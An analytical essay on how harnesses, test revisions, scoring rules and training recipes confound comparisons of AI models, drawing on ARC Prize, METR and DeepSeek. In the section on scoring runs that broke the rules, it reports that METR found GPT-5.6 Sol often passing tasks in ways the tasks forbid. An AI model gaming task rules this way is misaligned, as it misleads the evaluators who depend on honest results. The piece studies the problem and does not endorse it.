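In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at low effort. The 17.7-point gap is equivalent to almost ten games, which is a lot to attribute to chance. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result or define "none". According to OpenAI's documentation, Astra has five effort levels, not six, and its thinking can't be turned off.

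ARC Prize may have left the setting blank, in which case the model would have used its default level, but only the Standard results fit this explanation. In that harness, "none" scored 35.2% for $49,791, close to medium effort's 38.6% for $48,090. In the Provider Adapter harness, "none" cost 22% more than medium effort, and both its score and its cost continue the trend below low effort.

Alternatively, Astra may really have skipped its hidden reasoning and written its working in the visible reply. The Standard harness keeps replies but deletes hidden reasoning, so Astra could still use this working at its next move, unlike the hidden reasoning from a low-effort run. That would explain why "none" beats low effort only in the Standard harness. But it would require a setting that, according to OpenAI's documentation, doesn't exist, at least for ordinary customers.

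Separate counts of hidden and visible tokens for each run would settle whether "none" means no thinking. Until ARC Prize or OpenAI publishes them, we can't assume that the step from "none" to maximum effort compares no thinking with a lot of it. Starting from low effort avoids this problem, but the order of the changes then matters even more.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize initially wanted to keep developer-specific harnesses out of its official results. It argued in the April paper that the benchmark should measure the model, not the human intelligence built into its harness. Its main evidence was a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at a few public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0% both ways. Because the harness was fitted to some games and useless in others,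 a high score with it was little evidence of how the model would handle something new.

OpenAI's settings are different because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them this way. By this account, the Standard harness tests models under conditions few customers encounter. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use evaluations run with OpenAI's settings.

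François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the distinction. Responding to OpenAI's results, he said that harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits but that general settings available to every programmer are acceptable, The Decoder reports. He added that letting each developer use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the settings and costs were public. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, using Standard to compare models through one interface and Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. It still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

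Even a common harness favours models that write their conclusions into their replies over models that keep them in hidden reasoning. A dispute in July also concerned whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the same test software gave the two companies' models different amounts of memory. Developer-specific harnesses remove that handicap, but then a gap between two companies' models may reflect the quality of the companies' summarising software.

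These objections matter much less for two models from one developer. OpenAI built both Sol and Astra to keep their reasoning, so the Standard harness removes that ability from both, and the Provider Adapter harness would restore it to both. Either harness can measure the gain if both models use it. The practical drawback of the Provider Adapter harness is that Astra has already reached 99.9% with it, so its successors can gain at most 0.1 points, compared with 37 on the Standard harness.

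ARC Prize reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard one. That figure covers only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both, out of up to 480 (80 games at six effort levels). It excludes those that Astra solved only with the better memory, where the difference may well be larger.

### Claude Opus 5 in other harnesses

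Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows how much a harness with more tools can change a score, though the published results mix several changes. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% in the official harness. ARC Prize had little time before the release and tested only high effort, so this may not be the model's best score.

Two other results are at or near 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run of Opus 5 with the company's own harness, which saves every board to a file and lets the model search the history and write programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. Nvidia got 100%. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a summary of press coverage, describes Nvidia's harness as a supervisor that manages the model's memory. Agno, another vendor of agent software, lists a much lower score for Opus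 5 from an unfinished run in which the model had notes from GPT-5.6.

| Harness | Opus 5's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 30.16% | Semi-Private |
| Strands Agents | 99.95% | 25 games, the size of the public set |
| Nvidia | 100% | Not stated |
| Agno, with notes from GPT-5.6 | 59.13%, unfinished | Public |

The 30.16% and 99.95% scores probably come from different games as well as different harnesses, though Strands Agents presents the gap as intelligence that goes to waste without a harness. Developers have been able to study the public games since March, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's April paper calls the public games easier than the Semi-Private ones, but its testing policy now calls them harder. *Schema* can't settle which is right, because outsiders can't run the Semi-Private games.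 *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) avoids mixing hidden and public games by reporting its official score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games separately from its public results.

The code tools are another difference. A model that can write programs can rebuild a game in code, search thousands of possible moves in that copy and play only the best ones in the real game. The score doesn't count the simulated moves. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness on which Strands Agents based its own, the model built such simulators. ARC Prize advises reading those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human testers could not run code.

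Rich harnesses also leave little room to measure progress between generations. In Agno's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on the public games without notes from earlier runs, and completed 180 of the 183 levels. Astra could beat that score by at most 3.85 points, though in the Standard harness it leads Sol by 55 points on the Semi-Private games.

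## Trends across many generations when the tests themselves change

ARC Prize gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same games. Few tests can serve a long series of models in this way, because the best models soon solve nearly every task and leave their successors no room to improve. The organisation that runs the test then adds harder tasks, repairs bad ones or changes the scoring. From then on, a higher score can come from the test as well as from the model:

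score = f(B, R, T, H, Q),

where Q stands for the tasks, the grading and the statistics that turn grades into a score.

The main example is the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. After changing its tasks, METR published old and new values for the same models, so outsiders can see how much of the trend depends on Q.

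### How METR estimates a time horizon

The 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. The estimate takes four steps:

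1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
2. The model attempts each task several times in a harness, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the horizon.

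In its March post on the statistics, METR (2026) uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

A model's horizon is the human time for a task at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon was about 12 hours, but the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time was only about 70 minutes. That gap implies that its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, with a slope (β) of about 0.6. With that slope, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% would double the horizon. A doubled horizon can therefore reflect a fairly modest change in how many tasks a model gets right.

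The curve depends only on the ratio of t to h, so doubling the human time of every task would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. This weakens a common criticism, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all slow by the same factor, the horizons are too long but the trend is right.

An error that grows with task length distorts the trend more. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of tasks, in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length and that most of the longest ones are too high. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. The correction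 would hardly affect models before Opus 4.5, so the error makes recent growth look faster than it was.

### The same models on new tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, compared with 170 in the old suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of another 53, then estimated 14 of its 33 models again. These are some of the results:

| 50% horizon in minutes | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
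|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Changing the test suite raised Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, with no change to the model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, more than the 47% gap between o3 and GPT-5 on the old suite. The measured gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 shrank from 2.1x to 1.5x, while the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 grew from 34x to 89x.

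Mixing results from the two suites can make a gain look like a loss. The January table lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only on the old suite, at 173 minutes. That is 25% above GPT-5's value on the old suite but below GPT-5's value on the new one, 214 minutes.

METR moved to new testing software at the same time. It attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and three models it ran on the new suite with both the old and new software got nearly the same horizons. The results differed more on the old tasks, where switching to the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. This increased the ratio between the two models' horizons from 1.3 to 2.1.

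For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time of the horizon also fell, from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, but METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the early part of that trend line still uses their old values. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

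Horizon estimates can still be sensitive in odd ways. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 if METR changes the data so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures could pull the curve down.

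### How to score a run that broke the rules

A model sometimes passes a task in a way that the task's rules forbid. METR (2026) found a higher rate of such runs in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the runs that broke the rules | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
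| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The scoring rule therefore matters more here than a typical change of model.

Counting these runs as failures may underestimate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

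The scoring rule becomes a confound when two generations break the tasks' rules at different rates. Suppose both solve 60% of the tasks properly and the new model breaks the rules on another 10%. The new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor if those runs count as successes, and the same if they don't. If it instead breaks the rules on tasks it could have solved properly, METR's standard scoring rule makes it look worse than its predecessor. Reasoning training could change how often a model breaks the rules without changing what it can do. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect the rate.

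### Harnesses and token budgets

METR tries each new model on a small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness, then runs the full test. GPT-5 ran in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. GPT-5 had a budget of 16 million tokens and Opus 4.5 had 8 million. The harness and the token budget therefore both changed between these two models on METR's chart.

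In February, METR (2026) tested how much this matters by running the same two models in the coding products their developers had built for them. Across many resamplings of the data, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe only 14.5% of the time, so Codex may have been worse, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon.

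The budget therefore probably didn't limit Opus 4.5's performance. But METR makes sure each model has enough tokens instead of matching token use across models, so if a new model benefits from longer thinking, its horizon includes the full benefit.

METR's test also can't exclude a moderate effect of the harness. Its author doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, would more than double the horizon in Codex. A doubling would be small compared with the 89-fold rise since GPT-4, but larger than the rise from o3 to GPT-5. The result also doesn't carry over to other kinds of test, since Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

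### Leaked tasks, faulty tasks and chance

A test item leaks when it gets into a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share ℓ of the items and solves a share p of the rest, its score is

ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × p.

A model that can solve half the items and has memorised a tenth of them scores 55% instead of 50%. The extra five points come from training, but they would disappear on new questions. They can look like the effect of a better base model, because more recent pre-training text is more likely to contain the items, or like the effect of reasoning training, if the developer included the items in that training.

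The usual check is to compare public items with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' time horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

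METR found little evidence that a leak explains the drop. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate and the drop shows how far a handful of tasks can move a horizon. Even so, if removing the public tasks hardly changes Opus 4.5's horizon, it shrinks the measured gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

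Repairing faulty items can widen the gap between models. If a tenth of the items reject every correct answer, a model that can solve 80% of sound items scores 72%, and one that can solve 30% scores 27%. Repairing the items adds 8 points to the first model's score and 3 to the second's, so the gap grows from 45 points to 50. Comparing the stronger model's score after the repair with the weaker model's score before it gives a gap of 53 points. METR had good reasons to revise tasks with confusing descriptions or scoring errors, but such repairs can look like progress unless evaluators retest the old models.

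Chance matters most when the developer chooses which run to publish. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs is on average 2.3 points above the model's average score. A developer that reports the best of five runs for the new model and a single run for the old one would, on average, report a 2.3-point gain even if the two models were equally good.

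### Averages and launch tables that change

An index that averages several tests can stay the same even when scores on the individual tests change a lot. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, although OpenAI's launch table showed Astra 20 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, Astra's hallucination rate on knowledge questions fell from 92% to 51%, and it did better at long professional tasks. But it did worse on another set of economically important tasks, banking support, scientific Python and reasoning over long texts.

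Artificial Analysis soon replaced this version of the index with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets. Such a revision can turn a mix of gains and losses into an overall gain, so Astra's lack of progress on the old index reflected the index's weights as much as the model's abilities. For example, if a new model gains 20 points on one test and loses 20 on another, its score doesn't change on an index that weights the two equally, but rises by 10 on one that gives the first test three quarters of the weight.

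The mix of tasks can also shift without anyone revising a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers give the agents.

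That effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. In a mix of only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from a fifth to half would raise the same model's average success from 36% to 52%.

Launch tables can also change after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five metrics had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

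The last of these alters the size of the generational gain. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is 18 times Sol's first figure and 9 times its second. OpenAI had changed the amount of thinking only for Sol, the older model. It told Fortune that it was looking into restoring the lower figure.

OpenAI also told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Astra's gains of 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE may therefore be noise, but its 20-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is far too large to be. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, see the edits as a sign of rerunning tests until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies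 say what changed whenever they revise a score.

### What the slope can show

Revisions matter much less over several years than over one generation. In a January note on the method's limits, one of its main authors at METR (2026) writes that the slope of the long-run trend was always more important than any single horizon. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But models improved enormously on tasks of this kind between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, whether the gain was 34-fold or 89-fold.

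A change in the slope over a few months is less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration around its release could be real or a statistical artefact.

A well-measured slope still wouldn't show which input caused the improvement. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon depends on all four factors, with strengths b, r, t and k, and that each factor grows at a steady yearly rate g. Then

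yearly growth of log h = b·g_B + r·g_R + t·g_T + k·g_H.

METR's chart shows only the total rate of improvement, so any combination of causes that adds up to that rate fits equally well. Adding more models that fall on the same straight line doesn't narrow the possibilities. The doubling time is shorter for models since 2024, the year of o1, but reasoning training may not be the reason. Models also thought for longer in the same period, developers changed their base models, and switching to the new task suite alone cut the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89.

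Gains would be easier to attribute if one input changed abruptly while the others grew as before, as might happen with a new base model. GPT-5.5 might have been such a case, but METR's tracker lists it among the recent models without a time horizon. The tracker also marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable, which leaves little room to measure GPT-5.5's successors on the same task suite.

METR updated that suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts Astra's horizon at about a working week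 and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Dividing that week by Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would again compare results from two different suites.

Results on the new tasks hint at why models improved. Models kept getting better at tasks where a program can check the answer, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to checkable tasks, so we would expect this pattern if reasoning training produced much of the gain. But the pattern could also arise simply because tasks that require judgement are harder. METR's older suite consists almost entirely of checkable tasks, which probably makes reasoning training look more useful than it is for work in general.

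Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related complaint that horizons from such benchmarks far exceed what agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That series is also hard to interpret in either direction because the mix of delegated tasks changes, and researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

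Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can make stronger claims about what caused a gain. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

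The trend here also depends on which models are included. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are added. Even if the 80% is right, it explains only why research went faster, not whether the faster research improved the base models or the reasoning training.

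One series of measurements tries to hold written reasoning fixed at zero. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task Astra can do without writing out any reasoning, and puts the 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast from the same tasks put the horizon at about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Because the model writes no reasoning, growth in this horizon has to come from the network, so longer written thinking can't be the whole explanation for recent progress. The estimate is rough, however, because Astra solves nearly all of these tasks. It also depends on how completely the test suppressed Astra's thinking, which OpenAI gives ordinary customers no way to turn off.

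## DeepSeek's open-weight models: a known base and a published recipe

Outsiders can only presume which base model an OpenAI or Anthropic reasoning model started from. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, names its base models, publishes the weights of many of its models and describes how it trained them. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore compare the same base with and without reasoning training, which is impossible with a closed model.

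### Reinforcement learning on V3-Base

The base is V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, without any worked examples. The resulting model is called R1-Zero, and each step of its training went as follows:

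1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 attempts at each.
2. A program rewards an attempt for a correct final answer and for the required format.
3. The procedure compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same question, giving the attempt an advantage A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the network to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

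If all 16 attempts in a group earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that question. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, about 15% of groups contain at least one correct attempt, compared with about 93% when it solves the question 15% of the time. A stronger base therefore gains more from the same reinforcement learning, so B and R interact. DeepSeek's early trials with two much smaller models produced no meaningful gain on AIME.

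R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, its accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, rose only from 87.1% to 88.8%, and its score on a test of following format instructions fell from 58.6% to 46.6%.

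The score on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, rose from 20.1% to 30.3%, even though DeepSeek had added no new text for the model to learn facts from. An analyst seeing such a rise between two closed models might well attribute it to a better base model.

Because the base is the same, the reinforcement learning must have caused the 62-point gain on AIME. Answers also grew from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens, but this was mostly a result of the training, so its effect on accuracy is part of the training's effect. The exception is that DeepSeek doubled the length limit for each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. The last part of the curve therefore reflects the higher limit as well as more training.

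Some of the early gain may also come from learning the answer format. A base model hasn't been trained to put its answer where it must appear to be graded correctly, so 15.6% may understate how many problems V3-Base could solve.

It is unknown how much of the gain would remain at the old answer length, but outsiders could find out because R1-Zero and V3-Base are both available to download. They would need to score R1-Zero when it is stopped after about 500 tokens, and V3-Base when it is made to write 9,000 tokens.

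Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or 3.6% of the 2,783,000 that DeepSeek used for V3-Base. All the training for R1, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 hours, or 5.3%. Neither total includes preparatory experiments. Both shares fit Ho and Berg's estimate of less than 20% for early reasoning models, but they are well above Ord's 1%.

### R1 and the credit for supervised examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base in four stages, alternating supervised training with reinforcement learning, and tested the model after each stage.

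| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 |
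| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model. The score on this benchmark gained most from the final stage, which included training on general instructions and preferences. R1 scored only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on AIME and was 4.3 points below it on GPQA Diamond.

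The stages make it possible to credit reinforcement learning with nearly all of R1's AIME gain or with almost none. In R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone added 62.3 points to V3-Base's score, which is 97% of the 64.2-point difference between V3-Base and R1. But for the third stage of R1's training, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on the 800,000 examples, which brought it to 78.1% without any reinforcement learning on that copy of the network. The final stage then added 1.7 points, or 3% of the gain.

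The second calculation doesn't account for where the examples came from. About 600,000 of them were reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions generated by R1-Dev2, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Dev2's first examples came from R1-Zero. Supervised training passed on what these earlier models had learned through reinforcement learning, so the 3% measures only the last stage's contribution. If a closed developer publishes only "supervised training, then reinforcement learning", readers can't tell these cases apart.

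### An older model that learned from the newer one

DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to train V3, the ordinary chat model that it built on V3-Base and released a month before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distilling the reasoning model's patterns of checking and reflection into V3, and states that this notably improved V3's reasoning. This complicates the obvious comparison between R1 and V3, in which V3 scores 39.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 leads by 40.6 points.

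Comparing V3 with R1 therefore understates what reasoning training achieved, because V3 had already received some of its benefit through distillation. The gain is 64.2 points when measured from V3-Base, compared with 40.6 from V3. Distillation doesn't explain all of the 23.6-point difference, since V3 also had ordinary chat training.

DeepSeek also used V3 to clean up R1's first training examples and to grade some of the later ones, and it reused part of V3's chat data for R1. V3-Base is a cleaner starting point than V3 because DeepSeek distilled R1 into V3 after pre-training.

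Distillation can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning (RL) and another on examples from R1. The first scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the second scored 72.6%. If a closed developer trains its next model on the previous model's reasoning, the new model can improve a great deal without any increase in its own RL compute.

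### R1-0528 and the matched-token test

In May 2025 DeepSeek released an update called R1-0528. According to DeepSeek's model card, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, while the average number of tokens per question rose from 12,000 to 23,000. VentureBeat reports that DeepSeek attributed the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training.

The base is probably the same, but the evidence is indirect. The Decoder reports that the update kept the original architecture, and NVIDIA (2025) lists the network architecture as DeepSeek-V3-Base. Two networks can share an architecture and still have different weights after further pre-training.

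If the base is unchanged, the 17.5 points come from reasoning training and longer thinking together. Let L₀(n) be the old model's score when it uses n tokens per question, and L₁(n) the new model's. A matched-token comparison can use either length:

at 23,000 tokens: 87.5 − L₀(23,000)

at 12,000 tokens: L₁(12,000) − 70.

The published figures include neither L₀(23,000) nor L₁(12,000). On AIME, o1 gained 30 points for each tenfold increase in thinking tokens. If R1 gained as much, 1.9 times the tokens would add 8.5 points, putting L₀(23,000) at roughly 78.5%. Thinking would then account for about half of the gain and training for the other half. With an S-curve instead of a straight line, thinking would add 7.5 points. These estimates give only a sense of scale, because the slope comes from another company's model and an earlier year's exam.

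The starting score is uncertain too. Guo and colleagues report 75% for R1 on AIME 2025, not 70%. They cite only the second of that year's two exams, which may explain the difference. If R1 started at 75%, the gain is only 12.5 points, and the same 8.5 points make up about two thirds of it.

To measure the split, someone would have to run R1 and R1-0528 on the same questions, with the same prompt, sampling settings and output limit, at several thinking lengths, including 12,000 and 23,000 tokens. R1 has no effort setting, but a user who runs the weights can insert the marker that ends the thinking, which makes the model answer at once, or block the marker to make it think longer. The model wasn't trained for either intervention, so its scores may be lower at forced lengths than at lengths it reaches without intervention. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so the comparison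 would need other exams as well.

Extra tokens spent on separate attempts didn't close the gap between R1 and R1-0528 on AIME 2024. R1 scored 79.8% with one answer and 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers, which took about 64 times the tokens. It solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. R1-0528 scored 91.4% with one answer. One longer chain of thought might have helped R1 more than separate attempts did, so these scores don't settle how much of the gain comes from training.

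R1-0528 may also have had an advantage in its training data. AIME 2025 took place in February, after R1's release in January and before R1-0528's in May, so only the newer model could have trained on the exam's problems.

### V3.1: a changed base in the same architecture

DeepSeek changed the base in V3.1 but kept the architecture. According to its model card, V3.1-Base started from the original V3 checkpoint and was then trained on long documents in two phases, with 630 billion and 209 billion tokens. In the original V3, these phases had about 63 billion tokens each. The new total of 839 billion equals 5.7% of V3's pre-training text. This is mid-training, which counts here as part of the base.

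V3.1 can answer with or without thinking. DeepSeek published scores for both modes, next to those of R1-0528 and a March 2025 update of V3:

| Correct answers (%) | V3 (March update) | V3.1, thinking off | V3.1, thinking on | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 29.2 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
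| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 43.0 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 |

The two middle columns come from one network, so thinking causes the difference between them, which is 38.6 points on AIME 2025 but only 5.2 on GPQA Diamond. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model may still write out some working when thinking is off, and the result applies only to a network that already has reasoning training.

With thinking on, V3.1 scores about the same as R1-0528 on most of these tests. DeepSeek says V3.1 responds faster, which suggests shorter thinking but could also come from faster software. The base, the reasoning training and probably the amount of thinking all changed, so the similar scores could reflect gains and losses that cancel out.

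The large improvement is in tool use. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.1 scored 66.0% in non-thinking mode, compared with 45.4% for the March version of V3 and 44.6% for R1-0528. DeepSeek attributes the better tool use to post-training. But an agent repairing software has to keep track of a long history, and the new base was trained on far more long documents, so the base may also account for some of the gain. DeepSeek could separate the two effects by applying V3.1's post-training to the original V3-Base.

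On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, R1-0528 scored 8.9% and V3.1 scored 30.0%. Some of this gain may come from the harness, because R1-0528 followed a fixed workflow while V3.1 ran in DeepSeek's own search framework.

### V3.2 and V4

V3.2-Exp introduced a new method of attention, the part of a network that relates each token to the text before it. Comparing the model with its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, could isolate the effect of that method, but only if DeepSeek gave both models the same data and post-training. Even then, the comparison would test the architecture and reveal little about reinforcement learning. The share of V3.2's compute that went into post-training would not show how much reinforcement learning improved its test scores either. Estimating that would require scores from versions trained with different amounts of post-training compute.

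DeepSeek changed nearly everything between V3 and V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both have new attention methods and new connections between layers. DeepSeek also trained them with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, each more than twice as many as V3.

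The post-training also differs. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. A single model then learns to imitate all the specialists on text it writes itself. As with R1-Dev3, the finished model gets much of the benefit of reinforcement learning through imitation.

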